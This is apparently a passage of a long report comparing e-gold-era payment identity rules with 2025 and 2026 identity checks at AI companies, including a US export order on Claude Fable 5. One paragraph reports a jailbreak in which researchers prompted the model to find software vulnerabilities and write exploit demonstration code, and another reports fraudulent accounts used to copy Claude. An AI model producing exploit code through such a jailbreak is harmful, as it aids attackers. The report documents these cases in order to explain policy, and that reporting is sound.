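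Chief Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had rejected that argument in 2020, and she summarised her reasons in *United States v. Harmon* (2021). She found the letter unpersuasive, and she owed it no deference because the regulator had not intended it to have the force of law. COEPTIS had also described a system that would never convert its currency into national money, whereas OmniPay did so as a business. A similar letter in 2008 might have encouraged Jackson to go to trial, but it probably wouldn't have won him the case.

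In the forfeiture announcements, Maryland prosecutors argued that businesses like e-gold need licences because criminals prefer them to more closely regulated banks. That argument answers Jackson's broader complaint that the prosecution was misguided, but it does not address whether prosecutors should have disclosed the Florida draft.

Jackson also has a business reason for the petition. He and a partner, Roger Bass, have been developing a successor to e-gold called Global Standard, and he told Reason that the conviction shuts him out of the US market and is the first thing potential investors see. When the magazine went to press in 2021, both sides had filed motions and the court had not yet ruled.

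## How later payment rules tied limits to identity (2011 to 2026)

Eight weeks after Maryland prosecutors moved to take the money in e-gold's accounts, the US Treasury published a rule limiting how much customers could do without an identity check. The published terms of the e-gold plea had set no such limit. The rule took effect in September 2011 and covered prepaid cards, as well as codes, phones and other devices that give access to prepaid funds.

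### The American rule on prepaid cards

In its *Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2011), FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, exempted the cards it considered least useful to criminals. A gift card that works only at one retailer or chain is exempt if it gives access to no more than $2,000. A card that works more widely is exempt only if it gives access to no more than $1,000 and no one can load, spend or withdraw more than that through it in a day. It must also not allow use abroad, transfers to other cardholders, or top-ups from anywhere but a bank or similar institution. For all other cards, the company behind the card must put the holder through a customer identification program and keep the details for five years after the card's last use.

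An e-gold account had all three forbidden functions. By these standards, it would have needed a verified owner even with a $50 cap, because FinCEN considered where money could go as well as the amount.

The dollar figures were partly a compromise. Furniture shops wanted to refund expensive purchases onto gift cards, while law enforcement agencies warned that criminals could launder money by using high-value gift cards to buy electronics. FinCEN thought $2,000 would suit both. For much of the industry, the rule made existing practice compulsory. Most of the card programs FinCEN reviewed already limited cash loads or withdrawals to $950 a day or less, and virtually all reloadable cards sold in the United States already required verification above $1,000.

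FinCEN also had to decide who would check customers' identities. It estimated that 70,000 retailers sold prepaid cards, and many of them objected to examining documents at the till. Under the final rule, a shop can sell a card without asking for identification if the buyer has to identify themselves to the card company before using it. FinCEN expected fewer than 700 retailers to face the full set of duties. A bank, a payment processor and a program manager might also be involved in each card, so these companies must agree which of them will register with FinCEN and answer requests for records. e-gold and its exchangers never had such an arrangement.

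FinCEN estimated that collecting customers' details would take two minutes per card, or about 83,300 hours a year for 2.5 million new cards. That is little time per card, but some companies had warned that the rule would stigmatise customers without bank accounts.

### Virtual currency in 2013

Jackson had argued for years that transferring ownership of a metal was different from transmitting money. FinCEN (2013) addressed this argument in guidance on virtual currencies. Under this guidance, a dealer who sells gold to a customer is not a money transmitter, but becomes one by moving value from that customer's holding to another customer's account, as happened in an e-gold payment. If FinCEN had published this ten years earlier, Jackson would have had little basis for saying that the rules were unclear.

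The guidance divided the participants in a virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. Administrators are the companies that issue the currency and can redeem it. Administrators and exchangers generally have to register as money transmitters, but someone who only buys things with the currency does not.

FinCEN refused to treat virtual currencies as prepaid access, a category it limited to national currencies. A successor to e-gold therefore couldn't use the $1,000 exemption and needed an anti-money-laundering program from its first customer. Some of its duties still depended on the amount, since a money transmitter must verify and record the sender's identity for transfers of $3,000 or more.

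### Europe's shrinking allowance for anonymous money

European law lets a country waive identity checks on electronic money that carries little risk. Under a 2015 directive, a card could generally hold up to €250 without a verified owner, and a country could raise that to €500 for cards that worked only within its borders. In 2018, after terrorists used anonymous prepaid cards to prepare attacks in France, the European Union tightened these limits and cut the general cap to €150. A reloadable card can qualify only if it works in a single country and its holder spends no more than €150 a month. The holder may use it only to buy goods and services, and nobody may fund it with other anonymous electronic money. The 2015 directive also required checks on anyone redeeming more than €100 in cash, as The Paypers, a payments trade publication, explains, and the 2018 changes halved that amount.

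A new regulation will replace these national rules in July 2027. The European Commission had wanted buyers of even low-risk cards to supply extensive personal data, but the regulation keeps the €150 exemption, according to epay, a prepaid card business with an interest in the outcome.

Other thresholds in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) apply to one-off customers. A business must generally carry out checks on a single transaction of €10,000 or more. The threshold is €1,000 for crypto companies, and some checks apply to cash transactions of €3,000 or more, according to a European Parliament summary. But a customer who opens an account normally enters a "business relationship", and the checks then apply whatever the amount. Opening an e-gold account would have created such a relationship.

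### One customer in Mexico

Mexico has gone further than the United States or the European Union in giving each verification level its own limit. Its banks offer four levels of account and are adding a fifth. The limits are set in UDIs, units of account that rise with inflation. According to the business newspaper El Cronista, 6,000 UDIs were worth about 51,000 pesos in 2025, or 8.5 pesos each. The dollar figures below use that value and the official exchange rate for June 2026, 17.38 pesos to the dollar (Mexico's supreme court, SCJN, 2026).

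| Level | What the customer shows | Most the account may receive in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No identity documents | 750 UDIs (about $370) |
| 2 | Basic personal details and proof of address | 3,000 UDIs (about $1,470) |
| 2 Bis (new) | Official ID and proof of address, online | 15,000 UDIs (about $7,330), including at most 3,000 in cash |
| 3 | Fuller checks, in person or by video call | 10,000 UDIs (about $4,890) |
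| 4 | Complete documents | No general limit |

Suppose a woman in Puebla starts selling food from a stall. With a Level 1 card, she can receive about $370 a month without telling the bank who she is, and hold up to 1,000 UDIs (about $490) at any time. The stall will soon take in more than that. If she gives the bank her details and proof of address, she moves to Level 2 and can receive four times as much a month. For Level 3, staff have to confirm her identity in person or on a video call, as El Cronista describes. Level 4 has no cap, but it may require papers that a street trader doesn't have.

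The monthly caps apply to money coming in, as e-gold's "value limits" did. A customer can send on whatever she has received, so the bank controls her payments indirectly. Unlike e-gold's limits, the caps apply from the start, before anyone suspects her of anything.

Mexico's central bank announced Level 2 Bis, an account for small traders like her, in June 2026. She can open it online with an official ID and proof of address, and she doesn't need a tax number, according to the country's banking association, ABM (2026). In July, the finance ministry changed the identification rules to match and gave banks 18 months to adapt (SCJN, *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación*, 2026), so some customers may have to wait until January 2028.

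On these figures, the new account can receive 50% more than a Level 3 account, although its holder goes through a lighter check. The cap on cash probably explains why the limit doesn't depend only on how well the bank knows the customer. Four-fifths of the allowance must arrive electronically, generally from accounts whose holders other banks have already identified. The authorities accept a weaker check on the recipient because they can trace this money to its source.

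Mexico also limits some withdrawals by delaying them. Since 2025, the recipient of a transfer of 6,000 UDIs or more generally can't take the money out as cash, cashier's cheques or precious metals until the next banking day. The delay gives a fraud victim a few hours to notice.

Some people who want more of the poor to have accounts criticize low tiers. CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion based at the World Bank, has relayed the complaint that restrictive tiers give people an account but limit what they can usefully do with it. People can also be stuck in a low tier if the next one requires a document they can't get. One way around this is to let someone else vouch for them. The FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives an example from Sweden, where the bankers' association and the migration agency set up an online process for the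 agency to confirm an asylum seeker's identity to a bank.

### Splitting transfers to stay under a limit

Criminals can see from any published threshold what size of transfer to avoid. Splitting a large transfer into smaller ones to stay below a limit is called structuring. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a man with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days to avoid a report. Congress made this a crime in 1986, and it is a crime even if he earned the money honestly.

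Structuring is easiest when the limit applies to an account or a card. FinCEN's $1,000 exemption applies to each card, so ten cards can hold $10,000. The agency cited concern about "unlimited low denomination prepaid access" as a reason for keeping the three restrictions on what exempt cards can do. Someone with ten cards can spend $10,000 in the United States but can't combine the balances or send them to a partner abroad. FinCEN also set one limit that applies to each person. A retailer must have procedures to avoid selling anyone more than $10,000 of prepaid access in a day, or take on the duties of a regulated seller. But a retailer sees only its own sales, so the same person can buy more from another chain that day.

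The strength of a per-person limit depends on the price of an extra identity. To move a sum M under a cap L, a criminal needs M/L accounts, rounded up, and must pay for each extra one. Moving $100,000 under a $1,000 cap takes 100 accounts. If accounts are free, as they were at e-gold, the cap only slows the criminal down. If the cap applies to each person, the criminal needs 100 people or 100 stolen identities. At a hypothetical $200 each, these would cost $20,000, a fifth of the money. At $5 each, they would cost $500, and the cap would barely be worth having.

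Under European law, companies must add up a customer's linked transactions, so five payments of €2,000 can trigger the same checks as one of €10,000. But a company usually can't see what its customers do at competitors, so a person who opens accounts at five companies may get five allowances.

Enforcement can also hurt people who have done nothing else wrong. A shopkeeper may keep deposits below $10,000 because her insurance covers only that much cash, or because a bank clerk once advised her to avoid the paperwork. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration sampled structuring cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money, and reported in 2017 that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Repeated payments just below a limit justify asking questions, but they are weak evidence of a crime.

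### From Liberty Reserve to bitcoin

Many of e-gold's less reputable users moved to Liberty Reserve, a payment system in Costa Rica. Its founder, Arthur Budovsky, had run GoldAge, the Brooklyn exchanger, with Vladimir Kats. After New York convicted both men of running an unlicensed money transmitting business, Budovsky moved to Costa Rica and later gave up his US citizenship.

Liberty Reserve copied e-gold's open sign-up and removed some of what had made e-gold traceable. It asked for a name, address and date of birth but didn't verify them. An undercover agent opened an account as "Joe Bogus" of "123 Fake Main Street" and labelled one payment as being for cocaine. Users could hide their account number from the recipient for an extra 75 cents per transfer. They had to pay Liberty Reserve through exchangers, many in countries with little supervision, so the company didn't hold its users' bank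 details. When Costa Rica's regulator asked about its controls, the company built an online portal to show regulators its transactions and, according to US prosecutors, filled it mostly with fake data.

US authorities shut Liberty Reserve in May 2013, two months after FinCEN's guidance. When a court sentenced Budovsky in 2016, the Department of Justice put Liberty Reserve's totals at more than 5.5 million accounts and over $8 billion in transactions. He received 20 years in prison, whereas Jackson had received none, so the courts treated building a business for criminals more severely than tolerating them.

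Both systems had a central company that the authorities could prosecute, but Bitcoin, which started in 2009, has none. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger, and whoever knows the secret key to an address can spend the money there. A user can leave the key with an exchange, much as a customer leaves money with a bank, or keep it in a self-hosted wallet, which is software or a device the user controls. Creating an address is quick and free, and there is no operator to check identity or impose a limit. Addresses are pseudonymous, as e-gold accounts were, but anyone can read the ledger.

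### Checks at the exchanges

Regulators responded by requiring identity checks where people convert bitcoin into national currency. FinCEN's 2013 guidance had already made American exchanges register. The European Union's 2018 directive extended the EU's checks to exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys. In 2019 the FATF told countries to apply the "travel rule" to crypto companies. Under this rule, the company sending a transfer must give the names of the sender and the recipient to the company receiving it.

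When a customer withdraws to a self-hosted wallet, there is no company at the other end to receive the names that the travel rule requires exchanges to send. Since 30 December 2024, the European Union has required exchanges to collect the names of both parties for any transfer to or from a self-hosted wallet. The exchange usually gets them by asking its own customer. If the transfer exceeds €1,000 and the customer claims to own the wallet, the exchange must also verify that they control it. The customer might prove this by signing a message with the wallet's secret key, or by sending back a tiny sum that the exchange has specified.

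This test proves that a known person controls one address at one moment. It provides little information about the next payment, because the customer can immediately send the bitcoin to another self-hosted wallet, and the rules don't cover transfers that don't involve a company. From July 2027, European crypto companies also may not offer anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide transactions, though people can still keep their own keys.

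In December 2020 FinCEN proposed a stricter rule for the United States. Exchanges and banks would have had to verify the customer and record the other party's name and address when more than $3,000 moved to or from a self-hosted wallet. They would also have had to report such transfers when a customer's total exceeded $10,000 in 24 hours, which would have made structuring harder. Thousands of people objected, many because the reports would have let the government connect a person's name to the entire transaction history of a wallet address. FinCEN did not adopt the proposal before the administration changed in January 2021.

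### Do the checks work?

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether businesses carry out identity checks. For *Global Shell Games*, first published as a report in 2012 and expanded into a book in 2014, they posed as consultants who wanted to set up an anonymous company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that sell companies. International standards expect these firms to find out who really owns the companies they sell.

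The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to firms, so differences in the replies should reflect what the emails contained. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, the customer was a consultant on government contracts in a country known for corruption, or someone whose nationality and work for a charity in Saudi Arabia suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

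Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms were less willing to serve the apparent terrorist financier, but the apparently corrupt official got nearly the same access as an ordinary customer. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money made them less likely to. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in the United States and Britain, which suggests that outside pressure on the havens had some effect.

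The percentages cover only firms that replied, and some that didn't may have been turning away a suspicious customer. The study also covers only firms that sell companies. Many countries barely supervised these firms at the time, and banks may do better. The study is strong evidence that a duty to identify customers can exist for years without many businesses carrying it out, but it can't show what happens to crime when they do.

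Estimates of how much criminal money authorities recover are even less encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2011 that authorities probably seize or freeze about 0.2 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that member states finally confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. In a 2020 article on whether anti-money-laundering policy was the world's least effective policy experiment, Ronald Pol estimated its effect on criminal finances at under 0.1 per cent and calculated that compliance cost businesses more than a hundred times what governments recovered.

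Each percentage is the amount recovered, which governments know fairly well, divided by total criminal income, which nobody knows because criminals don't report it. Estimates of that total vary widely. The three figures also measure different things, so they don't show that recovery is getting worse. But the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of ten or more for the recovery rate to look respectable.

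Defenders of the checks argue more convincingly that confiscation was never the only purpose. The checks can make a fraudster give up because he can't open an account, or force him to give a launderer a large share of his takings, and neither effect leaves money to recover. Customer records also help investigators solve the underlying crime, sometimes years later. In 2016 a hacker stole nearly 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Investigators used the public ledger to follow the coins through thousands of transactions to accounts at other exchanges, some of which Ilya Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan, had opened in their own names. They needed the exchanges' identity records to connect the coins to the couple, who were in New York. In February 2022 the Department of Justice arrested them and announced that it had seized about 94,000 of the coins, then worth $3.6 billion.

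That case proves only that tracing can work. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the frauds that didn't happen. In *Chasing Dirty Money* (2004), Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman discussed one indirect measure, the price that launderers charge. If checks make laundering harder, the price should rise. But the available figures come mostly from court cases and undercover operations, and they vary too much to show a trend. The low recovery rates therefore understate what the checks achieve, and governments have spent decades expanding the checks without finding out by how much.

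## Identity checks on AI accounts (2025 and 2026)

Banks check their customers' identities because the law requires it, and e-gold did so under a plea agreement. OpenAI began its checks in April 2025 without a court order. Singh reported in Business Standard that the company wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that the change came after OpenAI had said it would remove some accounts from China and North Korea.

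### OpenAI's checks on developers

OpenAI first checked the identity of developers with API access. Each developer's software runs under an "organisation", the account that OpenAI bills, which may belong to a single person. To unlock the most advanced models and some extra features, someone had to verify the organisation with a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers API access. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations would not qualify.

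The 90-day rule dealt with the weakness Jackson had identified at e-gold, where a blocked user could open another account for free. But a person could still use one ID to verify about four organisations a year. By November 2026 OpenAI had tightened the rule. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access for anyone who attempts more, according to its help article *API Organization Verification*. This is close to Jackson's "one-human being/one e-gold User", although it does not by itself stop somebody from opening several unverified accounts with less access.

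OpenAI is also stricter about documents than e-gold, which accepted uploaded images. It requires a photo of the physical document and rejects scans, screenshots, photocopies and digital driving licences. It may also ask for a selfie to compare with the portrait on the ID. The selfie makes a stolen identity harder to use, because a thief with another person's passport must also look like that person or convincingly fake their face. Stolen identities misled investigators in the e-gold forfeiture.

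A company may also have to pass business verification. It gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, and describes what it does or how it intends to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may check these details against official records and screen the company for risk. This resembles due diligence at a bank, because OpenAI learns the customer's purpose as well as its name.

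Customers who fail OpenAI's check lose less than unverified e-gold users, who could make few or no payments from October 2008. They keep the access they already have but can't use models that require verification, so the gap between their access and that of verified customers widens each time OpenAI releases another such model.

Passing the check does not guarantee access either. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer complained that they had passed on 8 August 2025 and were still refused access. OpenAI warns that some models need a separate review or approval, so the refusal may have been deliberate. The customer had little chance of finding out, because OpenAI does not give further details of individual decisions. It also does not allow manual overrides of results.

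### ChatGPT and Claude accounts

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese-language article. The estimate is based on how old the account is, when and how its holder uses it, and what age the holder gave. ChatGPT blocks potentially harmful content for anyone the system classifies as a minor. An adult can lift the restriction with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the region.

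In June a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live video selfie. Wallstreetcn took this as evidence that the checks were spreading to ordinary users, but one screenshot isn't enough to show that. OpenAI says it occasionally asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions (OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*).

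Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its own checks in April 2026 through Persona, an identity-checking company. According to the forum complaint about OpenAI, Persona also approved the customer's documents in that case. Anthropic asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

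It is less clear who has to do this. Anthropic's help article mentions users who want "certain capabilities", "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures, which could cover almost anyone. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman gave a much narrower description when the company updated its privacy policy, effective 8 July. He said the change applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). Aciman was probably describing current practice, but the help article is broad enough for Anthropic to expand the checks considerably without changing its published terms.

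| Check | Who faces it | What they provide | If they fail or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developers | API customers who want certain models or features | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie; company details in some cases | They keep their existing access |
| OpenAI, age | ChatGPT users whom the system takes for minors | Selfie, ID or both | Content restrictions remain |
| OpenAI, eligibility | Users it occasionally selects | Government ID, for example | Not stated, but no exceptions |
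| Anthropic, individuals | Some Claude users, including those with flagged accounts | Physical ID, sometimes a live selfie | Not stated |
| Anthropic, organisations | Some organisations | Company details, plus a representative's ID and sometimes a selfie | Not stated |

OpenAI's checks cover both API access and consumer accounts. Anthropic does not say which products its checks cover. It verifies organisations, so it probably checks some API customers, but its help article doesn't make verification a general condition of API access.

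### Countries and owners

A customer who can prove their identity may still be refused because of their location or the country that issued their ID. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed opening an account from an "unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories it supports. It accepts residence permits, so a Chinese engineer living in Germany may be able to verify with a German permit.

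In September 2025, Anthropic also announced that it would refuse businesses more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those businesses operate. A good record therefore makes no difference for a software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company, just as it made none for e-gold's customers in high-risk countries.

A company's ownership is harder to check than a person's passport. A registration number proves that a company exists, but often reveals little about who controls it. The *Global Shell Games* experiment found that many firms will set up a company without asking for proper identification, so a determined buyer could use such a company to deal with Anthropic on its behalf.

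### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government imposed its own nationality rule. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called it the first export control to target specific AI models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

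Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, saying that it needed a government licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company noted that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

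Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

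The government had restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had been checking some users' passports and driving licences since April, but these checks did not allow it to sort Americans from foreigners.

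Part of the answer is that Anthropic had checked only some users. It described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and had told users that verification typically takes less than five minutes. At five minutes each, checking 100 million people would take about 8.3 million hours, roughly a hundred times the hours FinCEN expected its prepaid card rule to require in a year.

Proof of identity also isn't proof of nationality. The order's definition of "foreign" excludes US citizens and lawful residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A French citizen with permanent residence in Boston could therefore keep using Fable 5, although her French passport wouldn't show her resident status. An American driving licence wouldn't prove that a user was allowed access either, because foreigners living in the United States can get one. Anthropic would have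 needed citizenship or immigration documents, which its ordinary check did not require.

API access made the task harder still. Suppose a hospital software company in Ohio has an account with Anthropic, and its product sends doctors' questions to Fable 5. Anthropic can verify the company and the employee who opened the account, but the people typing the questions are the company's customers, some of whom may be foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to look for this kind of indirect access, including through internal tools and automated agents. e-gold had a similar problem with 1mdc, whose users held e-gold through 1mdc's accounts.

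e-gold also had months to introduce its checks, while Anthropic had to comply the same evening. A company that already held verified nationality for each user could have kept serving the Americans who used its website directly. But it would have had to collect that information from everyone in advance, in case a government later asked for it.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Their foreign employees could use it, as could Anthropic's own. For these organisations, the government had replaced a test of each user's nationality with a decision about the employer, a rule Anthropic could apply much more easily. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". That same week, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

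Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day to users worldwide, including those with API access.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, support joint research and help develop a common security standard. Its published commitments include no identity or nationality check. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Anthropic most likely made no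 such change, since Fable 5 is back on sale worldwide.

So the government first restricted who could use Fable 5, then settled for tighter limits on what the model would do for anyone. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This affects every user, including people who would gladly have shown a passport to avoid it.

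### Was it an export?

The order's legal basis was weak. As in the e-gold case, the argument depended on a definition, in this case whether answering someone's prompt counts as exporting a model.

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, US export rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, not its trained parameters or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release of technology. Harvard Law Review therefore called the government's probable reading "a considerable stretch". Lutnick had also cited a rule about military intelligence users from specific countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners from every country.

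The government's best reply is based on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A rival that collects enough answers can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its parameters, so access might amount to a slow release. But the export rules already allow something similar. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

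Members of Congress objected to the procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants that power set out in a statute with a fair and transparent process.

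### What the law requires

No general US statute requires a company that sells access to an AI model to run a customer identification program, but some laws give it reasons to know its customers. Sanctions limit whom an American company may serve, and the sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services. The Commerce Department can also try to restrict who uses a model by letter, as the Fable 5 order showed.

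Other duties concern the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois legislators have also passed a frontier model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release.

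Few of the many AI bills before Congress address customers' identities. The most detailed proposal for frontier models is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework covering topics such as risk thresholds, outside assessments, protection of the model's parameters and responses to serious incidents. The framework would not have to include customer checks, although a developer could choose them to reduce risk. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, either after a written finding or for 45 days on a preliminary one. That is closer to the process Anthropic asked for. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would impose a duty of care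 on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to e-gold's problem. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it would require companies to be able to suspend a particular account or user that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security consider a risk. The tracker's summary mentions no duty to verify users' identities. Without verification, a suspended user could return under another name, as blocked e-gold users did.

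Another bill targets foreign companies that copy American models, after three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which also reports the account figure, the bill would order assessments of such copying, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. These measures target the copiers and wouldn't require the model's provider to identify its customers. The bill's definition of copying relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) criticises it as too broad. If the bill became law in that form, breaking an AI company's own rules about who may open an account could lead to federal penalties.

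Lawmakers have been much more willing to require proof of age. California passed laws in September 2026 that extend age checks to AI chatbots (McConvey, 2026, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*). The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would make people prove their age before using almost any chatbot, including customer service systems and AI search. Ticking a box or typing a date of birth would not be enough (IBTimes UK, *What Is GUARD Act?*). Neither chamber had passed the bill by early August, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

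An age check could be much less intrusive than a KYC check, since a provider needs to know only that a user is over 18. But companies often establish this by checking a passport or the user's face, so a child safety law could lead far more people to identify themselves to AI companies than any of the bills about dangerous models would.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, often because they don't want to tell anyone they know. An identity check can attach a legal name to those conversations. Anthropic also requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A company may therefore hold a verified user's questions for a month, and a court could order it to hand them over. Such records can be far more personal than e-gold's ledger of payments.

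Stolen identity data is also hard to replace. A customer can change a password in a minute and replace a passport in a few weeks, but can't replace a face. Under Anthropic's July policy, a check may produce a template of the user's facial geometry as well as a photo. If one contractor holds IDs and facial data for several AI companies, thieves have a strong reason to attack it. In February 2026, news outlets reported that Persona had left some of its code exposed online. Exposed code is less serious than exposed passports, but it makes a company that stores passports harder to trust. SC Media noted that users have also criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

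A company can also ban someone by mistake after they have handed over a passport. Bans after verification evidently happen often enough for Anthropic's help article to include the question "Why did my account get banned after verification?" A wrongly banned user has given up their privacy and still lost access. Under a rule of one account per person, they can't open another, because the rule also blocks people the company has mistaken for criminals.

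Anthropic has answers to some of this. It says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies, that its own staff look at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and that it does not use them to train models. Persona encrypts the data, and its contract with Anthropic limits what it may do with them. Users who fail the check can try again and then contact Anthropic, and those who think they were wrongly banned can appeal. OpenAI's main concession is to let people who fail keep their existing access, so a mistake does less harm.

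These are reasonable precautions against misuse by the companies themselves. They protect less against theft, and Anthropic makes an explicit exception for valid legal demands. The companies can also change their promises. In an earlier version of its help article, Anthropic said that Persona would delete data in line with set retention limits and that the data would stay between the user, Persona and Anthropic. The newer version refers to "fraud prevention partners" and no longer mentions deletion, though it still directs readers to the privacy policy for details.

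Deleting everything would solve most of the storage problem, but it would conflict with the one-person rule, because OpenAI or its contractor can't recognise a person's second attempt without some record of the first. A scrambled version of the document number, rather than a picture of the passport, would be enough to catch somebody who used the same passport twice. It would miss somebody who verified one account with a passport and another with a driving licence. To catch that person, the company would have to keep something both checks have in common, such as a name and date of birth, or a template of the face.

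## How limits by verification level could work for frontier models

Most of the conditions on e-gold now have some counterpart at an AI company, but US federal law requires very few of them.

| Condition or restriction at e-gold | Closest counterpart in AI | Basis in US federal law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | ID checks at OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| Suspicious activity reports | Vetted customers report misuse to the company | No general duty; contracts only |
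| Supervision by the tax authority | Government tests of models before release | Voluntary |
| Outside consultant and gold auditor | Independent audits of developers | None; a bill would require them |
| Restrictions on some countries | Refusal of customers from some countries | Sanctions; a disputed export order, since withdrawn |

Country restrictions have the most legal backing. No US law requires identity checks, but China's internet regulator already requires them for generative AI, according to *KYC in the LLM Era*, a blog post by Didit, which sells such checks.

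Suspicious activity reports would be the hardest condition to copy. A money transmitter can start with the amount, because it has to report suspicious transactions only above a set size. An AI company would have to judge from the wording of a question about poisons whether the customer was a poisoner, a novelist or a nurse. A House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Secretary, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, but those reports would mainly cover models rather than customers.

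The closest thing to an activity report is a contract term in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which requires an approved organisation to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that anyone has misused its access. OpenAI then decides what to do, as e-gold's staff did before 2008.

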